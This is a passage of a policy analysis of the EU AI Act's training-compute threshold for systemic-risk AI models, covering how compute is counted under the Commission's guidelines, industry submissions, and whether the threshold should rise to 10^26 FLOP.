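Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and almost never more than about 14%. They acknowledged that techniques applied after pre-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but argued that every developer would use them, so the ranking of models would stay much the same. They thought it unlikely that a model could "leapfrog" others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training.

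OpenAI's 2025 releases somewhat weaken the case for training compute as a measure of capability. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (September 2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, although it came out about six months later and was more capable. Epoch's explanation was that reinforcement learning had begun to give better returns than more pre-training, and that OpenAI had not had time to apply it at full scale to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

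This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published its training compute. It also concerns the order of two models near the top, and Epoch did not place GPT-5 below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch expected the exception to be temporary, since developers could scale up reinforcement learning and then go back to larger models. The estimate is therefore evidence against using FLOP to rank the leading models, but it provides little evidence on whether a threshold can separate them from the rest.

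The advice to count pre-training compute alone also becomes weaker if developers move more of their compute into reinforcement learning, because the count will miss a growing part of the total. The Act's wording is better here because it refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training.

No method of counting training compute captures the compute a model uses at run time. A reasoning model can write out thousands of intermediate steps before it answers, or produce many answers and choose the best. The developer, or sometimes the user, can use more compute on each question without changing the model's parameters. Hooker identified this gap in 2024, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it in 2026 as something current thresholds still don't capture.

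Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute at run time can improve performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. They say the figures are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes.

The extra run-time compute makes each answer cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. A company with millions of users could rarely afford this, but a criminal with one hard question might. A training threshold is therefore a better guide to what a mass-market product does than to the most a determined user can get out of it. Capability tests have a similar problem, because their scores depend on how much run-time compute the tester allows.

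### Safeguards and number of users

Google used the example of a careful and a careless developer with the same FLOP total to argue that safety measures change risk without changing compute. This is true, but safety measures also change risk without changing capability. Two equally capable models can have different filters, parameter security and misuse monitoring, and a test of what the models can do would rank them the same. Heim and Koessler add influences on risk that are outside the developer's control, such as how many people want to misuse AI, how well institutions cope with attacks, and whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more.

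Estimating risk directly would perhaps be ideal. Heim and Koessler agree in principle, but point out that there is little historical data on general-purpose AI and that it could go wrong in very many ways. An estimate would take a lot of work and could miss the scenario that matters. It makes sense to do that work on only a few models, so regulators need some other way to choose them. I find this a convincing reason to use compute to decide who has to assess risks, but not to decide which safeguards they need.

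The argument about users is harder to answer, because the number of users does affect risk and is not directly connected to training compute. A moderately capable model in a popular search engine can mislead far more people than a better model with a few thousand subscribers. Heim and Koessler rate the number of users as a strong indicator of some risks, mainly accidents and to some extent misuse. It is a poor indicator of others, because thieves can steal a model's parameters before it has any users, and a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend may cause harm during testing.

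Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users alongside compute, since a developer learns that number only after release, as Google had pointed out. The EU does something similar. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider its impact on the internal market, which Annex XIII presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That presumption does not classify the model by itself, so a popular model below 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designates it.

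### Compute as a first filter

The argument for the threshold is mainly practical. Developers can easily estimate a model's training compute before they train it. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model or its data. A developer can deliberately train a model to do badly on a benchmark, but using less compute with the same training method to stay under the threshold also makes the model weaker.

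Heim and Koessler compared training compute with ten other measures on these points. The table shows four of these eleven measures. The ratings are their own judgement, which they describe as a first pass.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before development | Outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
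| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, reach much the same view from a legal starting point. The 2025 law journal article comes mostly from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. They add that training at this scale costs millions of dollars, so a threshold can exclude universities and small firms. They also say that compute does not track every risk and that new algorithms could sharply cut the amount a capable model needs. They recommend that lawmakers treat a threshold as a filter, with a way to update it. Heim also co-wrote this article, so the two papers are not fully independent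 support.

Some of these advantages have weakened since 2024. Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, warned that the threshold gives providers a reason to optimise their models to stay under it without making them any less dangerous. Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to evade assumes that developers keep using the same methods, but distillation, reinforcement learning and run-time compute all change those methods. I have seen no evidence that DeepSeek designed V3 with the European threshold in mind, and its limited access to advanced chips is enough to explain why it used compute sparingly, but a developer that wanted to avoid the threshold would now know how to do so.

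Cost is also becoming a less reliable guide to which companies are above the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $7 million, and they cite a finding that AI chips' computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $2.6 million three years later. The lower cost means smaller companies can cross the threshold, but it doesn't make the resulting model any more dangerous.

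The number of models above the threshold is growing. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model, Inflection-2, that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25 FLOP, and a few more that outsiders had estimated to be above it. By the end of that year, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 in Epoch AI's data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 by the end of 2028, and of 81 above 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is much less useful for directing a regulator's attention if it covers 165 models than if it covers a handful.

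For a first filter, missing a dangerous model is a worse error than flagging too many models, because flagged models get a closer look and a missed one may get none. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which fall below the threshold, are therefore a bigger problem for its defenders than unremarkable models above it. The Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, so the value of the compute test depends on whether the AI Office watches those models and is willing to act.

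Heim and Koessler think that compute should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should then determine which protective measures a developer has to take. Under Article 55, crossing the compute threshold itself brings duties to mitigate risks and secure the model, as well as to test it. Heim and Koessler view this favourably because codes of practice could match the measures to the test results, and because providers can argue for an exemption. A provider that believes its model is harmless has less reason to do so, because the duties apply while the Commission considers its argument.

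### Microsoft's submission and the CERRE paper

Some developers were once open to compute thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues record that in May 2023 OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability "or resources like compute" as a starting point for governing superintelligence, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate.

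Microsoft was still close to that position two years later. On 23 June 2025, while the Commission was preparing its guidelines, Microsoft sent Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy a document titled *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The document (SG2506230035 in the German Bundestag's lobby register) has no named author, but the register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, filed it.

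The AI Office asked whether training compute is currently the best metric for generality and capabilities. Microsoft answered that capability evaluations are the best metric because they assess the model directly. It warned that a compute threshold could cover too many models and overlook large gains that developers achieve with relatively little compute. But it accepted compute for the near term, for the sake of legal certainty, and called it "the most appropriate quantitative proxy indicator" among the options under discussion.

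Microsoft compared compute with two alternatives, the amount of training data and the amount of money invested. It considered data a much worse guide, because quality matters more than volume and nobody has a good way to measure quality. It considered investment even less closely related to capability. Microsoft also noted that providers would have to track compute anyway, for example to work out a model's energy consumption.

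Microsoft's document is not entirely consistent about tests. In the summary, Microsoft says that benchmarks cannot yet give enough legal certainty to rely on them fully, because models soon reach the top scores, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones and there is no standard approach. Later it calls capability-based evaluations "more reliable and future-proof" than indirect proxies. These statements are consistent only if the second describes how Microsoft expects testing to develop. Microsoft mostly agreed with Heim and Koessler about what to use in 2025, although it also wanted the compute threshold raised.

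*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, November 2025) was more critical. It was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a not-for-profit think tank whose members are companies, regulators and universities. The paper acknowledges "support and/or input" from four members: Amazon, Microsoft, the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT and the technology company TCS. CERRE says that the research is independent and that these members bear no responsibility for it, but Amazon and Microsoft sell AI models and cloud services, so the paper has links to the industry.

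Meyers and colleagues argue that the Act largely followed the principle of technological neutrality, that a law should not favour or penalise a particular technical method, until lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules rely on a single measure, training compute, which is tied to one way of building AI. They question whether training compute is a sufficient criterion for risk, or even a necessary one, and expect it to quickly become a poor proxy as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. They recommend only that the AI Office "reconsider the role" of compute thresholds in light of technical developments.

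A model can be highly capable without a large amount of training compute, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show, and a model trained with a large amount can still be mediocre. The Act allows for both cases by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and exempt models above it. A rule based on benchmarks would not be fully neutral either, since it would favour developers whose methods happen to do well on them. The stronger part of the CERRE criticism is about speed. The Commission has to exempt or designate models one at a time, and if techniques that save training compute become normal, it would have to make so many exceptions that the threshold would determine the status of very few models.

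## What should count towards the 10^25?

Article 51 refers only to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111 in the preamble adds that this includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training material written by a model. The words "such as" mean that other activities may count too.

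Whether discarded training examples count can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 10^24 to have a model write training examples, of which the developer keeps the best tenth. If all the examples count, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and the law presumes systemic risk. If only the kept examples count, the total is 9.3 × 10^24 and the model stays below the threshold.

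### The draft and the final guidelines

The AI Office put its first answers to public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025, in a working paper titled *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The Commission showed member states a revised text on 30 June and published the final guidelines on 18 July. Microsoft made its submission to the German economics ministry in June, after the consultation had closed and a week before member states saw the revised text.

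The European Commission says it took the replies into account, together with advice from experts convened by its Joint Research Centre. We found no published summary of the replies, and no reply on the counting rules from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral. We can compare the known requests with the final text, but we can't tell which of them changed it.

The July 2025 version of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still appears to be current. On 1 May 2026, its download page gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date and offered no revised version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm note of 30 July 2026, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but it describes the 2025 criteria. The July 2026 date is probably an error for July 2025. The AI Office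 did issue a set of frequently asked questions in 2026, which covers compute thresholds and modified models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### What goes into the total

| Compute used for | Draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, with learning from human feedback as an example | Counts where it updates the model's parameters |
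| Training a reward model that scores the answers | Not addressed | Does not count |
| Synthetic data that is not public | Counts | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Synthetic data that is public | Counts | Does not count |
| Research and small test runs | Does not count if before the main run | Does not count if only people learn from it |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not addressed for the finished model | Does not count |
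| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Not addressed | Does not count |
| Training an existing model whose parameters the developer starts from | Counts | Counts |

The general rule became broader between April and July. In April, the AI Office limited the count to activities that form part of training or feed directly into it. Under the final rule, providers should account for all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", with a list of exceptions that may change as technology does.

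Synthetic data is the most awkward item. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter, whereas training on it takes about 6. But the developer also pays for the tokens it throws away. Ignoring the prompts, the compute is roughly

C_syn ≈ 2 × P_g × K / r

where P_g is the number of active parameters in the model that writes the data, K the number of tokens kept and r the share kept. If the writing model is the same size as the one in training and the developer keeps a tenth of the output, the data costs more than three times as much to produce as to train on. At a keep rate of one half, it costs two-thirds as much. A developer that bought the dataset may have no idea what the rate was. The AI Office recognised this in the draft and allowed reasonable estimates, as long as the developer documented its method.

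In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find those 10. But if an entire data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, that compute does not count. The difference is whether the work contributes anything to the model beyond what the staff learned from it.

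Neither document covers large pre-training runs that the developer abandons. By the same logic, a run would not count if the developer only learned lessons from it. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the parameters, the compute used to produce that copy probably counts.

The exception for public synthetic data exists because a developer that collects text from the web often can't tell which of it a model wrote. But as worded, the exception also seems to cover data that a developer generates and then publishes itself. Publishing the data in the example at the start of this section would lower the total from 1.02 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model.

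Excluding the teacher's training matters more. The developer of a student model that learns from a teacher's private outputs has to count the compute used to generate those outputs, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. Distillation therefore still lets developers get more capability for the same declared total, which Pistillo and Villalobos wanted regulators to correct for. But counting the teacher's training would put a small student of a very large teacher over the threshold, however weak the student was.

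Reinforcement learning leaves some room for dispute. The model writes many attempted solutions before each update, which takes forward passes, as generating synthetic data does. The Commission doesn't mention these attempts by name, but its general rule would include them, as would its reasoning about discarded samples. A developer could still argue that they don't contribute "directly" to updating the parameters. As developers use more compute for this stage, whether these attempts count will affect more models.

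The exclusion of evaluations is easier to defend. A developer just below the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test its model less.

The full count applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For models that do not pose systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data can therefore count towards the systemic-risk threshold but not towards the lower threshold for being a general-purpose model.

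### Estimates and the margin of error

In the draft, the AI Office presumed an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. This limit was tight. In the AI Office's own example, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the design-based method gave 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP and the hardware-based method gave 2.1 × 10^22, a difference of about 6%.

The final guidelines replaced this with the 30% margin, which applies to the figure the provider reports. A model whose true total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP could have an acceptable estimate of 7.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold, and a model that took almost 1.3 × 10^25 could have an acceptable estimate just under 10^25. Providers rely on their best judgement but have to document their assumptions.

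The margin of error for estimates does not move the threshold, which refers to the compute actually used. The Commission expects a provider whose first estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute use, and to notify the Commission if the total crosses it. The margin protects a developer that has made an honest mistake, but does little to protect one that can see from its logs that it has crossed the threshold.

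Both texts count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so training with less precise numbers saves time and memory but doesn't reduce a developer's total. The Commission lets developers leave out operations that they repeat only to save memory. A developer that counts chip-hours would have to subtract these, because chip-hours include the time spent on the repeats.

The Commission also changed what providers have to estimate before the main training run. Under the draft, they only had to estimate pre-training compute, because the AI Office thought it was still the vast majority of the total. Now they have to estimate cumulative compute, including later stages. Under the draft, a developer planning 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^23 of fine-tuning would have had no reason to notify until the fine-tuning approached. Under the final rules, its initial estimate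 should be 1.01 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

Training after release can count too, because the Commission tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring throughout the model's lifecycle. This is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". A provider that sells a model just below the threshold and regularly updates it could object on that ground.

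### When another company changes the model

Many companies train a finished model further on their own data. The question is when such a company, called a downstream modifier, becomes a provider with duties of its own. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in spring 2025 that the Act contains no FLOP figure for deciding this. The Commission set its own figures, so it can revise them without a delegated act.

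The AI Office first proposed fixed amounts:

- A modifier would take on the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.
- If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier would take on the systemic-risk duties above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- If the original was below the systemic-risk threshold, the modifier would add its own compute to the original's, provided it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to. It would take on the systemic-risk duties if the sum exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

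The final guidelines replaced this with a relative test. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the new one is too. The test uses a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed limit, a company modifying a large model would reach the limit after much less data than one modifying a small model.

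By the usual rule of thumb, a bank fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would have reached the draft's lower limit after about 1.2 billion tokens, or perhaps 12,000 books. Under the final rule, it would reach the limit after about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used for pre-training. Very few companies outside the large AI developers will get near that. The Commission says that few modifications meet the test now and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

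### A model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The example of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP plus 2 × 10^23 shows how much depends on who does the fine-tuning.

| Who fine-tunes the model | Draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Systemic-risk model | Systemic-risk model |
| Another company that knows the original figure | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Not a provider |
| Another company that can't find out or estimate it | Provider of an ordinary general-purpose model | Provider of an ordinary general-purpose model |

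The original developer gets the same result both times, because its fine-tuning counts towards the cumulative total. At 1% over the threshold, it would have a reasonable case for rebuttal. The European Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, along with benchmark scores and other evidence, when it judges whether the model is among the most advanced.

Under the draft, an outside company would have taken on the full set of systemic-risk duties for the whole model, not just the change. Under the final rule, it would become a provider only if it used more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it has used about a sixteenth of that.

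The bottom row of the table shows an odd result. If a modifier can't learn or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model below 10^25, that is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The company in the example is above this, so it has to document its changes, while a better-informed competitor doing the same work does not. The company can usually avoid this by establishing that the original took more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is easy to do for a model near the systemic-risk threshold.

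The final rule also leaves a gap. The modified model took 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but nobody has to assess it for systemic risk, because the modifier is not a provider and the original model took only 9.9 × 10^24. The AI Office had proposed adding the compute used for the original model and the modification because the original would never have gone through such an assessment.

The gap is limited because a single modifier that uses no more than a third of the original training compute can take a model from just under 10^25 to at most about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier that uses more becomes the provider, and the original compute then seems to count towards its total, because the Commission counts the training behind any parameters a developer starts from. Someone who fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service, without holding the parameters, may not count as a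 separate modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, based on who controls the parameters.

### The lower threshold moves from 10^22 to 10^23

The Commission also had to decide how much compute makes a model general-purpose. Recital 98 of the Act suggests models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", but doesn't specify an amount. The AI Office looked at four models with roughly one to a few billion parameters, which had taken between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

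In July the Commission raised this to 10^23. It dropped the two smallest examples, explaining that non-commercial groups had trained such models purely for research and that they didn't represent the models the Act should cover. It also added six others. Seven of the eight models in the new sample were trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. The tenfold increase therefore came from choosing different examples, not from a different view of what general-purpose means.

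The 10^23 threshold still leaves many models in scope. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The modality test also changed from the draft, which covered models that generate text or images. The final version added speech and video, but counts images only if the model makes them from text. Because the criterion is only indicative, a versatile model below 10^23 can also meet the definition.

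### What industry asked for

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, brokers and other firms in the wholesale markets, replied to the consultation on 15 May 2025. Its *Consultation Response* (2025) rejected compute as the sole test of whether a model is general-purpose, and suggested also looking at the kinds of input a model accepts and the range of tasks it performs. AFME's members use these models more than they build them, so their main worry was becoming providers by accident.

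AFME's answers aren't entirely consistent. It accepted 10^22 as a reasonable threshold for now, and agreed that compute was the best available measure of how much a company had modified a model. But it also said that fine-tuning should make someone a provider only if it significantly widened what the model could do. Its practical complaint was more convincing, that developers often don't want to disclose their compute, so a company modifying a model may need a number it can't get.

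| Request | Outcome in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: leave out compute used for synthetic data | Granted only for data that is public |
| Microsoft: accept estimates while there is no standard method | Granted, with a 30% margin |
| Microsoft: stop adding the original and modification compute together | Granted for modifications of up to a third |
| AFME: do not rely on compute alone | Compute kept, as an indicative criterion alongside what the model generates |
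| AFME: treat narrow fine-tuning as ordinary use | No such exemption, but the one-third test spares almost all of it |

Microsoft did well on estimates and modification, though the draft had already allowed estimates where exact figures were impractical, so the AI Office was already moving in that direction. The Commission could hardly have given Microsoft everything it wanted on synthetic data, because recital 111 names synthetic data generation and guidelines cannot rewrite the Act. On the lower threshold, AFME got ten times more than it had asked for, which suggests that others had pressed harder or that the Commission's own experts had changed their minds.

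### Who checks the figure

All these rules depend on the developer applying them to its own records. The developer declares its total to the Commission to only two significant figures, so the model in the example, at 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, would appear as 1.0 × 10^25, which doesn't show whether it is above or below the threshold.

A developer that estimates its model's training compute to be below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission might never learn that an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP was wrong. The AI Office can ask for the developer's technical documentation, unless the model has the open-source exemption.

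Outsiders can check some parts of the total better than others. A large pre-training run shows up in a cloud company's records because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to check, because a developer can spread the work over many months on the same machines that serve its customers. AFME suggested that cloud companies might change their terms of service to report compute to customers, as some report carbon emissions. The same records would also help a regulator.

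In November 2026, three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter on AI safety to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state or government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute use and evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, also campaigns on AI risk. The newsletter's summary of the letter mentions no case of a provider understating its compute.

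The AI Office's preference for technical talks may work for a developer that has notified it, since it can ask how the developer calculated its compute figure. Talks are less useful for finding a developer that should have notified and didn't.

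## Should the threshold be raised to 10^26?

The counting rules matter mostly to models close to the threshold, whereas a tenfold increase, to 10^26 FLOP, would free most models now above it from the presumption of systemic risk. Microsoft asked for this increase in June 2025 in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, its submission to the German economics ministry. It wanted the Commission to speed up a delegated act making the change, ideally before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

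Microsoft argued for 10^26 because it considered 10^25 "too blunt" and said it risked covering less capable models than lawmakers had intended. The point about intent has some support, because the Commission had aimed the figure at the frontier of 2023, and by mid-2025 a model like GPT-4 was well behind the frontier. But Microsoft did not name any models that it thought the law had covered by mistake, or explain why the threshold should be 10^26 rather than, say, 5 × 10^25.

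### France, Germany and the experts

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. This argument differs from Microsoft's because relief for local firms would be a reason to raise the threshold even if the models in question were at the frontier.

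No known document shows France or Germany asking for 10^26 or any other figure. The closest is a German proposal, reported in heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, to revise the criteria that decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities and to delay the rules for high-risk systems by one year. New criteria could mean a higher threshold, additional tests or both. In a reply to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, the federal government also confirmed that in October 2025 it issued a position paper on the EU's planned changes. The request it mentions from that paper is to drop the Act's separate fundamental-rights impact assessment. For France, MLex's account is the only evidence.

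Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Their own statements have not surfaced either, and Bertuzzi's summary does not make clear whether they wanted the threshold raised or lowered, although the call for easier rebuttal suggests they were worried about catching too many models. It is also unclear what they wanted to add, since the Act already lets providers rebut the presumption. Bengio does not seem to want weaker enforcement. CERNAI, a centre at the University of Pavia, lists him among the signatories of an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over systemic-risk models. Someone could support both a higher threshold and strong enforcement if they wanted the AI Office to concentrate on fewer, more capable models.

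### What it costs to reach each line

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, estimated that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $10.4 million and one of 10^26 FLOP costs $104 million. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Under these assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes 3.5 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million, which Clark multiplied by 1.5 because training runs rarely go smoothly.

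These estimates are on the low side. The peak speed Clark used applies to 8-bit calculations, and an H100 is only half as fast with the more common 16-bit ones. With the speed and utilisation in the Commission's own example, 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $17 million on Clark's other assumptions, and 10^26 FLOP would still cost ten times as much.

Clark concluded from the costs that very few US companies were likely to have spent $100 million on one training run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that these included Mistral, with its Mistral Large model. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems" than it had expected when it drafted the law.

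The number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew, as predicted. Heim and Koessler knew of only a few in July 2024. By mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33, and another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. At least a dozen of the 33 had come out by the end of July 2024, so part of the increase comes from researchers estimating the compute of models that already existed.

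The 33 models came from 12 developers. Four of these (Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu) are Saudi or Chinese and may not have offered the models in the EU. The other eight (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection and Mistral) are not many more than the "handful" of companies the Commission had in mind. Clark's guess about Mistral fits Epoch's estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large, though that estimate is uncertain.

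### Which models lie between the two lines

Published counts differ partly because most developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. It rates ten as speculative and gives no figure for eight of those. Where it lacks training details, it often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tried the method on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the threshold. Counts also depend on whether researchers treat fine-tuned versions as separate models, which Epoch does not.

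The table applies both thresholds to some of Epoch's estimates.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Confidence | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | Probably | No |
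| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low | Yes | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Yes | Unclear |

Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a compute figure, 23 are between 10^25 and 10^26. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26, and Epoch's range for Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in August 2025, as Microsoft wanted, the presumption might have clearly covered only one model.

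Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP looks like too large a step, even for someone who thinks the rules should cover only the frontier. OpenAI's o3 was among the most capable models of spring 2025. Epoch has no compute figure for it, but believes its base model was probably at least as capable as GPT-4o, which Epoch puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If o3's base model took about that much, o3 would have reached 10^26 only if OpenAI had used some 6 × 10^25 more on later training. A threshold of 10^26 could therefore have missed a leading reasoning model while covering a less capable one with more pre-training.

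The threshold could also be set between 10^25 and 10^26. At 3 × 10^25, 13 of the 25 models would have fallen below it, including GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2, while Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o would have remained above it. No published request for an intermediate threshold is known. Epoch's estimates are too imprecise for outsiders to say with confidence whether many models would fall above or below such a threshold, but providers know their own totals.

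### How long a tenfold rise would last

If the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, the frontier catches up with a tenfold rise after

t = ln 10 / ln g years

If the training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months. The frontier would then be as far above 10^26 as it was above 10^25 at the time of the change. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the historical growth rate at 4.6 times a year, which gives 18 months, and growth of four times a year gives 20. Growth in compute would therefore have offset an August 2025 increase in the threshold by early 2027.

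Counts of models show a similar pattern. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI projected how much compute the world would have for AI, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided it among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, and the table gives the median cumulative number of models, with the 90% interval in brackets.

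| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

By the end of 2026, about as many models should be above 10^26 as were above 10^25 two years earlier. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove about 69% of models above 10^25 from the presumption of systemic risk at the end of 2026, but only about 51% at the end of 2028.

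Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its more cautious and more aggressive scenarios for 2027 give 10 and 80. The projection of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but this agreement is limited confirmation because both projections extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning checked that their method's intervals contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years.

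Neither projection estimates how many models the EU regulates. Developers may release some models only in other countries, and companies that heavily modify a model could add to the total. Kumar and Manning also note that a regulator with too many models to oversee can expand its capacity and lighten the duties for less risky models instead of excluding them.

The 17 months apply if the threshold is meant to mark the frontier. If the aim is instead to spare smaller companies, as France and Germany seem to want, a tenfold rise would keep small developers out of scope for much longer, provided that chips keep getting cheaper at the same rate. Computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, so the cost of a given run falls tenfold in about seven years. On Clark's figures, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run would not fall to $10 million until around 2031.

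### Relative and absolute risk

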